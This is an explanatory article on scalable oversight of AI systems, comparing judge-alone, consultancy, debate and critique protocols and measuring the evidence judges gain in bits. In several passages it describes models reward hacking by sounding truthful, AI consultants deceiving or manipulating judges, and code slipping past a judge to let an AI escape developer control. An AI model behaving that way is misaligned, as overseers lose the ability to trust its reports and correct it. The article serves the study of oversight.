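# How Much Evidence Human Overseers Extract from AI Systems, Measured in Bits

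## What does a human overseer of an AI system do?

A human overseer checks what an AI system produces and decides whether to accept it. The overseer may be a contractor rating chatbot answers or a programmer reviewing code that a model wrote. Researchers call whoever makes this decision the judge, even when a weaker AI model stands in for the person. The decision often shapes the system too, because developers train models toward the outputs that judges approve. Scalable oversight is the study of how a judge can keep doing this work once the system is more capable than the judge.

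The training method that gives judges this influence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The truth of an answer affects this training only through the ratings. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) says the method has worked so far because checking an output is usually faster and easier than producing a good one. The paper expects this advantage to run out when even seasoned experts cannot reliably assess models' work. A rater who cannot tell a true answer from a false one has no reason to score them differently. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) says RLHF then trains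 models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well.

People already struggle with some of this work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The raters could search the web, and they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, which can only have lowered the human figure. A majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the human majority did better than the AI, 71.3% to 60.5%. McAleese and colleagues found a similar shortfall in code review at OpenAI, where contractors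 spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example but caught far fewer deliberately planted bugs than AI critics did.

Random mistakes by raters do limited harm because they tend to cancel over thousands of ratings, but training pushes the model toward mistakes that most raters share. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. Their approval is therefore a poor guide to how well they are checking. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Much AI safety research consists of such tasks.

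### One question, four procedures

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which AI systems give the judge material before the judge decides. The protocols are easiest to compare on a single yes-or-no question, and McAleese and colleagues supply a good one. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if the file lies inside the directory "/safedir", and ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with the directory's name. The judge must decide whether the function does what the user asked. The correct answer is no, because the function would also open files in a neighbouring directory such as "/safedir_old", whose name starts with the same characters.

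In the simplest procedure, the judge works alone, reading the request and the code and answering yes or no without help from a stronger system. A judge who has never seen this kind of security hole will probably answer yes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses the judge alone as the baseline for the protocols it tests, and a protocol that does no better than this baseline adds nothing. Baselines differ between studies. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), "direct" answering means that the model solves the problem from scratch, which measures how hard the task is. The paper's closest equivalent to the judge alone is a judge who sees the proposed answer but no argument for it.

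In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose the consultant's side at random, so half the time it must argue for the wrong answer, here that the function is safe, even if it can identify the flaw. Because the odds are even, the judge learns nothing from which answer the consultant defends. What the judge learns depends on the quality of the argument and on the questions the judge asks. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, with a single expert whom the judge cannot trust. Their judge decides when to stop and then reports a probability for each answer, for instance 70% that the function is safe and 30% that it is not. The judge's credence is the probability the judge reports at a given moment, and the prior is the probability the judge gives before the protocol begins.

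In open consultancy, the system chooses which side to argue. This is closer to ordinary use, because the overseer is often someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. The system's choice is evidence, since a capable system is usually right. In tests by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant model chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, and on 84% of text-only questions where nothing was hidden. But the judges, which were also AI models, were about equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one. A model that wrote the faulty function and missed the flaw will defend its work without lying, so the judge can't find the error by looking for dishonesty.

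In debate, a second, equally capable system argues for the opposite answer, and the judge hears both. In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge first states a prior. The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and the judge and debaters take turns until the judge ends the debate. The judge reports a new credence at every turn and loses a little of the final score for each extra round, which gives the judge a reason to stop when another round is unlikely to help much. In the file example, one debater has to defend the function, while the other can point to "/safedir_old", a path the judge did not have to think of and can check in a minute.

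Debate relies on the hope, which goes back to the 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. This depends on the judge as much as on the debaters, because a refutation is useless if the judge cannot follow it. In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman conceded that this kind of debate fails if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

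Critique assistance gives the judge an AI-written list of faults in the answer under review. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained for this purpose, quotes a passage from the answer and comments on it. On the file function, it flagged the path check and recommended a safer one. No system defends the answer, so the judge has to sort real faults from imaginary ones. Critics report bugs that don't exist, and the contractors commonly rejected some of the comments. The judge then gives a rating or verdict on the answer. Elasky and colleagues use a format partway between critique and debate, in which one system proposes an answer and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The critic's agreement gives the judge evidence that a list of faults alone does not.

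### Standing in for a more capable system

To test any of these protocols, researchers need the overseen AI system to be better than the judge at answering questions whose right answers are already known. This difference in ability is called a capability gap, and researchers create it for the test.

The cleanest way to create a knowledge gap is a hidden-text task, in which the debaters or the consultant can read a source and the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, and their judges saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Since the stories are invented, general knowledge doesn't help, and in 91% of the debates the judge's prior was between 45% and 55%. The judge in these tasks lacks a document, whereas the judge of a much more capable system might have every document and still not follow the reasoning.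 Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did best when they read the article themselves, a remedy that will not exist for a gap in skill. Another problem, which Bowman mentioned, is that the debaters end up quoting the whole story if the debate runs long enough.

In visible tasks, the judge sees the same problem and materials as the AI systems, and the gap in ability comes from pairing a stronger model with a weaker one. Elasky and colleagues paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles by itself, with a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, that solved 12.5%. The gap was much smaller in one of their programming pairs, at 67.7% and 59.0%. Automated tests determine who was right, so no expert has to, but this also means that human oversight matters least on these tasks.

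An older design, "sandwiching," places a model between people who are worse than it at some task and people who are better. Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model. For example, people who cannot program might try to match what expert programmers get from a coding model. In the version described by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the experts may not help along the way and only judge how well the others did at the end.

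Bowman and colleagues also ran the first small trial. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions. Others were about QuALITY stories and had a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the whole story. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts.

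| Share of correct answers | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, which was encouraging at the time, but the result rests on eight people. The researchers dropped two of the original ten participants, who had done so well unaided that the model could add little. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question, feedback that nobody supervising a superhuman system will have. On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help. This was a larger rise than in their accuracy, and their calibration (the match between stated confidence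 and the share of answers that are correct) got worse.

Sandwiching is still in use, for instance in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), but it needs people who outperform the model. Cotra recognized that models would eventually outperform everyone. She argued that a technique that had worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working when models moved from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Her argument is reasonable for a small step like that, but much weaker for a large one.

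### The score before the debate

Most studies of oversight report how often the judge ended up right, but that number alone can be badly misleading. If a judge is right 85% of the time after a debate but was already right 84% of the time before it, the debate contributed almost nothing.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for their answer both before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments that few members of the public know well. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85% but fell to 79%, a drop that might be chance (p = .068). Human judges rose from 41% to 58%. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with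 a mistaken view of the general topic. The final scores alone would not show the effect of the debate. The human judges gained the most but still finished last by a wide margin, and Claude Sonnet 4 would have done at least as well without the debate.

A judge's final accuracy can understate how much a protocol helped. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were right 84% of the time, no better than GPT-5.2 before it had read any debate. But the human judges started close to 50%, so nearly all of their accuracy above chance came from the debate.

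A judge can also score well without evaluating the answers. In the open consultancies of Kenton and colleagues, a judge who agreed with every consultant would have been right on 88% of the hidden-text questions but caught none of the errors. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues replace plain accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct answers and on incorrect ones.

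Comparing the judge with a baseline removes much of the problem, though it matters how the researchers obtain the baseline. Kenton and colleagues measure the judge alone in a separate condition, which yields two averages. Suppose 84 of 100 judges are right without a debate and 85 are right with one. The debate may have corrected a single judge, or it may have corrected eight and misled seven, which would make the protocol far more worrying. Carro and colleagues can tell these cases apart because they question the same judge before and after the debate. However, asking for an opinion first may change how the judge listens. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. A debate may therefore go better after such a question than it would in everyday use.

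Comparing a judge's answers before and after a debate doesn't show how much the judge's confidence changed. One judge starts out 55% sure that the file function is unsafe, which it is, and finishes at 95%. Another moves from 49% to 51%. By accuracy, only the second judge improved, going from wrong to right, even though the first judge's confidence rose far more. Measuring the debate's effect on each judge requires comparing their credences, usually in bits.

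## How can the evidence a judge gains be measured in bits?

A bit is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers. A judge who thinks the file function is as likely to be safe as unsafe has one bit to learn, and a judge who is already 90% sure has less. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures the remaining uncertainty by a quantity called entropy. If the judge gives one answer probability p and the other 1 − p, the entropy is

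H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A judge's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, measured as entropy, is 1 bit when the judge is 50% confident in an answer, 0.72 bits at 80%, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at certainty. Entropy is the average surprise the judge should expect from learning the answer, where the surprise of an outcome is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability. An outcome with an even chance carries one bit of surprise when it happens, and an outcome with a one-in-eight chance carries three.

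Entropy depends only on the judge's own probabilities, so a judge can have almost zero entropy and still be wrong. The logarithmic score also depends on which answer is right. When the experimenters reveal the right answer, the judge's score is log₂ of the credence the judge gave it. The score is 0 if the judge was certain of the right answer and −1 if the credence was 50%, and it falls without limit as the credence approaches zero.

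This score gives judges a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the function is unsafe. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88, while reporting 95% gives −1.35, which is worse than the −1 from reporting 50%. In general, a judge who believes q and reports p expects q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = q. A score equal to the credence itself would reward exaggeration, because the same judge would expect 0.70 from reporting complete certainty and only 0.58 from reporting 70%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when reporting one's true belief gives a higher expected score than any other report. Michael and colleagues scored their judges in bits, deducted 0.05 for each extra round, and proved that this score is also strictly proper.

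The evidence a judge gains on a question is their final score minus the score their prior would have earned. This equals log₂(final credence / prior credence), where both credences are in the true answer, and it is averaged over questions. The judge who moved from 55% to 95% gained 0.79 bits, and the one who moved from 49% to 51% gained 0.06 bits. Gains from successive rounds add up to the gain for the whole debate.

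A judge who starts with 50% confidence in the true answer can gain at most one bit on a question but can lose many more. Ending at 1% loses 5.6 bits, and ending at 0% loses infinitely many. To avoid infinite losses, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), a study of AI judges, keeps every probability between 0.1% and 99.9%.

### Evidence as a shift in the odds

Codebreakers were adding up evidence on a logarithmic scale before information theory existed. Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that the British government has since declassified, works with odds, meaning the probability of a theory divided by the probability that it is false. Turing's "factor principle", a form of Bayes' theorem, is

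final odds = prior odds × (probability of the data if the theory is true / probability of the data if it is false)

Turing's example is a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of it, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. This man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. In Turing's made-up statistics, these facts are respectively 8/3, 12/5 and 10 times as common among men who die of heart failure as among other men. Multiplying the three factors gives 64, which raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Turing took logarithms so that clerks could add scores instead of multiplying factors. In bits, the three facts are worth 1.42, 1.26 and 3.32, a total of 6, which raises the log odds from −2 to 4.

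*Weight of Evidence*, a 1985 survey by Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. Turing's unit was the deciban, and a bit is 3.01 decibans. Good thought a deciban, which moves a judge from 50% to 56%, was about the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive. If he was right, people can barely notice an argument worth a third of a bit, and small differences between two reported credences mean little on any single question.

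In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good allows weights of evidence to be added only if the pieces of evidence are statistically independent once the truth is fixed. Debates often break this condition. For example, two arguments that rest on the same quotation are not independent, so a judge who adds their weights counts the quotation twice. Turing also warned that the calculation compares only the theories someone has thought of, so a judge can collect strong evidence for one answer over another when both are wrong.

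Weight of evidence and evidence gained can differ greatly. An argument with a weight of 2 bits multiplies the odds by four. If it favors the right answer, a judge who starts with 10% on that answer moves to 31% and gains 1.62 bits. A judge who starts at 50% moves to 80% and gains 0.68 bits, and one who starts at 90% moves to 97% and gains 0.11 bits. Good's survey objects to measures of support that depend on the prior, including the logarithm of final over prior probability, which is the evidence gained. The objection is sound if the aim is to grade the argument. But a measure of how much the judge benefits has to depend on the prior, since even a conclusive proof can add only 0.15 bits for a judge who starts at 90%. Weight of evidence equals the log ratio of final to prior probability for the true answer minus the same log ratio for the false one. For the judge who moves from 50% to 80%,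 that is 0.68 − (−1.32) = 2 bits.

### What a verdict is worth

When a study records verdicts but no credences, researchers can treat the judge as a communication channel, with the truth as the input and the verdict as the output. Medicine offers a precedent. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement of diagnostic tests*, Good and a colleague named Card first described patient and doctor as such a channel in 1971. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the truth from knowing the verdict:

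I(truth; verdict) = H(truth) − H(truth | verdict)

The last term is the average entropy that remains after the judge's verdict, with each possible verdict weighted by how often the judge gives it. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley used Shannon's work to derive a measure of the information in an experiment. It depends on what the experimenter knew beforehand, and Lindley intended it for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes Lindley's measure as widely used. Other measures exist, though, and *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) found no general agreement on what qualifies as a measure of information.

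A judge's accuracy, a, can be converted into bits if the two answers are equally common and the judge is equally accurate whichever one is true. The uncertainty before the verdict is then 1 bit. Every verdict is right with probability a, so H(a) bits of uncertainty remain after it. The mutual information is the difference, 1 − H(a). The table gives values from this formula, along with the weight of evidence in a single verdict, log₂(a / (1 − a)).

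| Accuracy | Mutual information (bits) | Weight of one verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| 85% | 0.39 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 3.17 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 4.25 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 6.63 |

Accuracy overstates how much information weak judges provide. A judge who is right 60% of the time is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy but provides only 3% of the available information. Near chance, the information in bits is about 2.9 × (a − ½)², where a is the judge's accuracy, so doubling the margin above 50% quadruples the information. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds about as much information as raising it from 50% to 85%.

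Ordinary review work satisfies neither assumption, because most of what a capable model writes is correct and reviewers miss more faults than they invent. Suppose a judge reviews 200 functions, with these invented results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct functions | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Faulty functions | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The judge is right on 168 of the 200 functions, or 84%, which the simple formula converts to 0.37 bits. The full table gives only about 0.11 bits. Before any verdict, a function has an 80% chance of being correct, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. Among accepted functions 86% are correct, and the entropy is 0.57 bits. Among rejected functions a third are correct, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Acceptances make up 88% of the verdicts and rejections 12%, so the average entropy after a verdict is 0.62 bits, and the mutual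 information is 0.72 − 0.62, or about 0.11 bits before rounding. A judge who accepted every function would be right 80% of the time but would provide no information about which functions are correct.

In this example, rejections supply most of the information, even though a rejection raises uncertainty about whether the function is correct from 0.72 bits to 0.92. Someone who knows the judge's record and hears "reject" should lower the probability that the function is correct from 80% to 33%. The expected log ratio of new to old probability is 0.74 bits after a rejection and 0.02 after an acceptance. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* does the same calculation for a medical test with three possible results, which provide 0.227, 0.343 and 0.625 bits. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.345 bits.

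Some studies report accuracy, a, without the full table. If they also give the proportion of answers that are correct, p, the mutual information is at least H(p) − H(a), which is 0.09 bits here. When correct and wrong answers are equally common, this minimum equals 1 − H(a), the value in the conversion table, and errors that are mostly of one kind can only raise the mutual information above it. For example, a judge who accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones is right 75% of the time and supplies 0.31 bits, compared with the minimum of 0.19.

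Mutual information is also as high for a judge who is reliably wrong as for one who is reliably right. The formula 1 − H(a) has the same value at 10% accuracy as at 90%, because anyone who knows the judge's record can reverse the verdicts. Li makes the same point about AI judges, noting that one that is right 30% of the time contributes as much as one that is right 70% of the time if whoever combines the votes has labelled examples to learn the bias from. Without labelled examples, the bad judge simply misleads people. Evidence gained does reflect this harm. From an even prior, a judge who puts 90% on the chosen answer and is right 10% of the time supplies 0.53 bits of mutual information per question but gains −2.0 bits of evidence. Anyone who reports the mutual information of an oversight protocol should therefore also say whether the judge tended to be right or wrong.

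Two other quantities are measured in bits. Bits read is the amount of text the judge inspects. A debate of 6,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, is 48,000 bits, and the judge may gain one bit of evidence from it or none. Bits returned is the information in the label that goes back to the AI system. It is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no verdict and just under 7 bits for a credence given as a whole percentage. A judge who decides yes-or-no verdicts by tossing a coin returns one bit per question but gains no evidence.

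### The price of overconfidence

Credences should be more informative than bare verdicts because they also show how sure the judge is, but they can be less informative when taken at face value. In an invented example, a judge starts from an even prior on 100 questions and gets 75 right. The judge reports 99% confidence on 60 of the questions and gets 51 (85%) of them right. On the other 40, the judge reports 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right.

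This judge's verdicts alone supply 0.19 bits per question, but the evidence gained from its reported credences averages 0.01 bits. Each confident success adds 0.99 bits and each confident error subtracts 5.64, so the nine errors cancel the gains from all fifty-one successes. The total is therefore only about the 1.2 bits that the forty hesitant answers add together.

Recalibration means replacing each reported credence with the share of reports at that credence that prove right. Someone who knew this judge's record would read "99%" as 85% and leave "60%" unchanged. The same reports then yield 0.25 bits per question, more than the verdicts do, because they separate the questions on which the judge does well from those on which the judge does little better than chance. Li shows that perfect recalibration lowers the average logarithmic loss to the conditional entropy of the truth given the reports,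 so any loss above that level is due to poor calibration.

In practice nobody has the perfect correction, so researchers fit a simple curve to labelled examples. Platt scaling multiplies the judge's log-odds by a slope and adds a constant. For the invented judge, a slope of 0.38 and a constant of zero correctly turn 99% into 85% but also lower 60% to 54%, and the gain is 0.24 bits instead of 0.25. Beta calibration, the method Li mainly uses, has separate slopes for log p and log(1 − p), so it can correct confident yeses and confident noes by different amounts. Li fits the curves on half of the data and tests them on the other half, since a curve tested on its own training data looks better than it is.

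This kind of overconfidence is common enough to matter. Michael and colleagues found it among their judges at credences above 90% in every condition they ran. Recalibration can undo much of its effect in an experiment, where the answers are known. An overseer of a more capable system has to estimate the correction from easier questions, and it may not hold for harder ones.

### What the judge already believed

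Researchers need the judge's prior for each question, because an average hides differences between questions. Suppose judges know nothing about half of the questions, and on the rest they are 90% sure and right 90% of the time. They learn nothing from the debates they then read, so they report the same credences afterwards. A researcher who assumed a prior of 50% on every question would credit the debates with an average of 0.27 bits per question, even though the judges had all of that information before reading them.

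When a study records verdicts before and after the protocol, the matching quantity is conditional mutual information:

I(truth; verdict | prior judgment) = H(truth | prior judgment) − H(truth | prior judgment, verdict)

It measures how much information the final verdict adds for someone who already knows the judge's first opinion. If judges never change their minds, the measure is zero, however accurate they are. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a quantity of the same form to measure what one representation inside a machine-learning system adds to another.

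The formula can give a higher figure to a debate that misleads more judges. In the earlier example, a debate raised the number of judges who were right from 84 to 85 out of 100. Assume that the two answers are equally common and errors are symmetric. The final verdicts then add 0.03 bits to the first opinions if the debate corrected one judge and misled none, and 0.10 bits if it corrected eight and misled seven. In the second case, judges who kept their opinion are right 91% of the time and those who changed it are right about half the time, so knowing whether a judge changed opinion helps predict whether the verdict is right. Only someone who sees both opinions can use this. For anyone who sees only the final verdict, both debates raise the information from 0.37 bits to 0.39. A study that reports a conditional figure should therefore explain who would know the judge's first opinion when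 the protocol is in real use.

### Information that a reader cannot use

The request and the code together determine whether the file function is safe, so a reader with unlimited time and skill would learn nothing more from a debate about the code. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on a text can increase its mutual information with anything else. Two debaters who only reason about code that the judge can also see are performing such a computation. By Shannon's measure they contribute zero bits, which is wrong for a human judge, who can learn from the debate because their time and skill are limited.

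Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solve this by putting the reader into the definition. Their example is a set of encrypted messages from an enemy. The messages contain the enemy's plans in full, and an analyst who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a given reader is able to apply. H_V(truth) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any rule in V can reach without the text, and H_V(truth | text) is the lowest it can reach with the text. Usable information is the difference:

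I_V(text → truth) = H_V(truth) − H_V(truth | text)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule. For a limited reader, it can be close to zero even when the text determines the answer, and computation can increase it. For example, decrypting the messages creates usable information where there was almost none. A critic who points to "/safedir_old" does something similar for the judge of the file function, because the path follows from code the judge could already see.

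Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse, so a reader with limited computing power can predict the output from the input but not the input from the output. Critique and debate need questions with a similar asymmetry, where a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm.

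Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the text, and they take the best rule in V, so usable information is never negative on average. It can be negative on a single item, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this means the model would have predicted better without the input. The definition is too generous for human judges, who do not reliably pick the best rule open to them and can't always ignore a persuasive argument once they have read it. Their average evidence gained can therefore fall below zero, and a low figure may mean that the material was too hard for them or that they used it badly. Training the judges and repeating the test would help to distinguish these two causes.

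### How precise is an estimate from 150 judgments?

Experiments with human judges are small, so bit estimates from them are rough. For example, a well-calibrated judge might start at 50%, always end 85% confident in the chosen answer, and be right 85% of the time. The judge gains 0.77 bits when right and loses 1.74 when wrong, so the average gain is 0.39 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.89. With 150 independent judgments, the standard error is 0.89 / √150, or 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.53 bits. Converting the confidence interval for accuracy into bits gives nearly the same range. If two protocols have 150 judgments each, chance is an unlikely explanation only when their averages differ by at least about 0.2 bits, which is the difference between 75% and 85% accuracy.

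Overconfidence widens the interval around a judge's average, because a few large losses dominate the total. For the hypothetical judge who reported 99% confidence too often, the interval extends 0.3 bits on either side of the average. Adding or removing one confident error among the 150 judgments changes that average by 0.04 bits.

Weight of evidence is at least as noisy. Turing found that when evidence comes in many small independent pieces, the variance of the total weight is about twice its mean, measured in natural logarithms. A mean of 2 bits therefore comes with a standard deviation of about 2.4 bits. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) gives a heuristic argument that the spread is generally comparable to the mean. With that much spread, an average over a handful of cases is nearly worthless as an estimate.

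Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information. If a researcher sorts 150 judgments into ten levels of confidence and calculates their mutual information with the truth, the result will average about 0.04 bits even when confidence and truth are unrelated. For yes-or-no verdicts the excess is only 0.005 bits, which is one reason to use few categories.

Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information converge on the true value. The error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many judgments. Their bound on the error covers the worst case and is very loose for small samples. With 150 judgments and credences limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, one term of the bound alone is about 4 bits at 90% confidence, while the usable information being estimated cannot exceed 1 bit.

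All these figures assume independent judgments. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates, but they took several questions from each story and sometimes ran more than one debate on the same question. If overlaps like these left a study with the equivalent of 75 independent judgments, its margins of error would be 1.4 times as wide.

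## Does more information for the judge mean better oversight?

The oversight protocol that gives judges the most evidence, measured in bits, is not necessarily the best one. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) give a counterexample called OpenTrust, in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed it without checking would have been right just as often.

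Such a judge also scores well in bits. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the judge, who knows this, always reports 90% confidence in the system's answer. (Under OpenTrust, the judge reports certainty and would lose infinitely many bits at the first error.) Starting from an even prior, this judge would gain an average of 0.53 bits, compared with 0.39 for a well-calibrated debate judge who is right 85% of the time. But the trusting judge would give false answers the same 90% confidence as true ones, so training on the judge's ratings gives the system no reason to stay honest. If the system began to lie, the judge's confidence would not change.

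### How much honesty pays

Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better a system does by arguing for the truth. Researchers run the protocol twice on the same question. In one run the system argues for the true answer, and p(true side) is the judge's final credence in that answer. In the other run the system argues for the false answer, and p(false side) is the judge's final credence in the false answer. The agent score difference is

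agent score difference = log p(true side) − log p(false side)

The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. A judge who gives 90% to whatever the system argues has a difference of zero. In Sudhir and colleagues' example, the judge gives 80% to a truthful system's answer and 60% to a lying system's answer. The difference is 0.29 in natural logarithms, or 0.42 bits. If the judge starts from an even prior and the system is equally likely to be truthful or lying, the judge gains 0.18 bits of evidence on average, which is the mean of a 0.68-bit gain from the truthful system and a 0.32-bit loss from the lying one.

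Debate is a special case. When two identical systems argue at the same time, swapping their sides doesn't change the transcript the judge sees, so p(false side) is 1 − p(true side). The agent score difference is then the judge's log odds on the true answer. If the judge starts from an even prior, these log odds equal the weight of evidence that the debate supplied for the truth, so giving the judge more evidence for the truth also raises the honest debater's reward.

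A judge can also reward honesty without learning anything. Suppose a judge is already 80% sure of the true answer and ignores the system. The agent score difference is log₂(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits, but the evidence gained is zero. The system does best by repeating what the judge already believes. This rewards honesty on questions the judge can already answer, but scalable oversight is about questions the judge can't answer, so the agent score difference cannot replace evidence gained.

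Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The advocates were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score whose formula simplifies to 2 × [p(true side) − p(false side)], which runs from −2 to 2.

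| Protocol | Agent score difference (quadratic) |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Assigned consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but its lead over the judge alone corresponds to only 7 to 9 percentage points in the gap between the two probabilities. The low scores for consultancy are more surprising, because it differs from the single argument mainly in letting the judge ask questions. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave the consultant a chance to manipulate the judge. The consultants' prompt may also be partly responsible, since it differed from the others and told them that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative. Because it used one weak judge and easy arithmetic, it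 is more useful as an illustration of the measurement than as a ranking of the protocols.

The experiment also depends on how well a model lies when told to. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges questioning AI consultants were right 74% of the time when the AI defended the right answer and 87% when it defended the wrong one, so the AI deceived them only 13% of the time. A protocol tested with a model that lies badly looks good on both measures, but neither result would carry over to a model that lies well.

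Even when the average difference is high, a system that always picks the side with the higher score will lie on every question where the difference is negative. Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst differences as well as the average, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge might let an AI system escape its developers' control.

### Is assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

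Random assignment of sides offers some protection against blind trust. If the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always gives the consultant's answer 90% loses an average of 0.74 bits. From an even prior, the evidence gained on a question is

1 + ½ log₂ p(true side) + ½ log₂(1 − p(false side))

This is positive only if p(true side) is larger than p(false side), which is also the condition for a positive agent score difference. A study that runs a consultant on both sides of every question, as Kenton and colleagues did, and also records the judge's credences can therefore report both measures from the same runs.

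Assigning the consultant a side at random makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own comparison. Sudhir and colleagues say more bluntly that a win for debate amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should instead compare debate with open consultancy, in which developers train the system to argue as convincingly as possible for whichever side it picks. If the truth is easier to argue for, a system rewarded for winning will learn to defend it, even if honesty itself is not rewarded. This again requires a positive agent score difference. In one toy example, the judge reads only Spanish, and the expert does not know this. The expert must quote from a large collection of texts, few of them in Spanish. Debate does little better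 than chance, because the judge cannot read most of the quotations. But an expert free to choose a side does best by always defending the truth, in case the judge can read the quotation. Roger takes the trained expert's choice as the final answer, so the answer can be right even when the judge learned nothing about the question.

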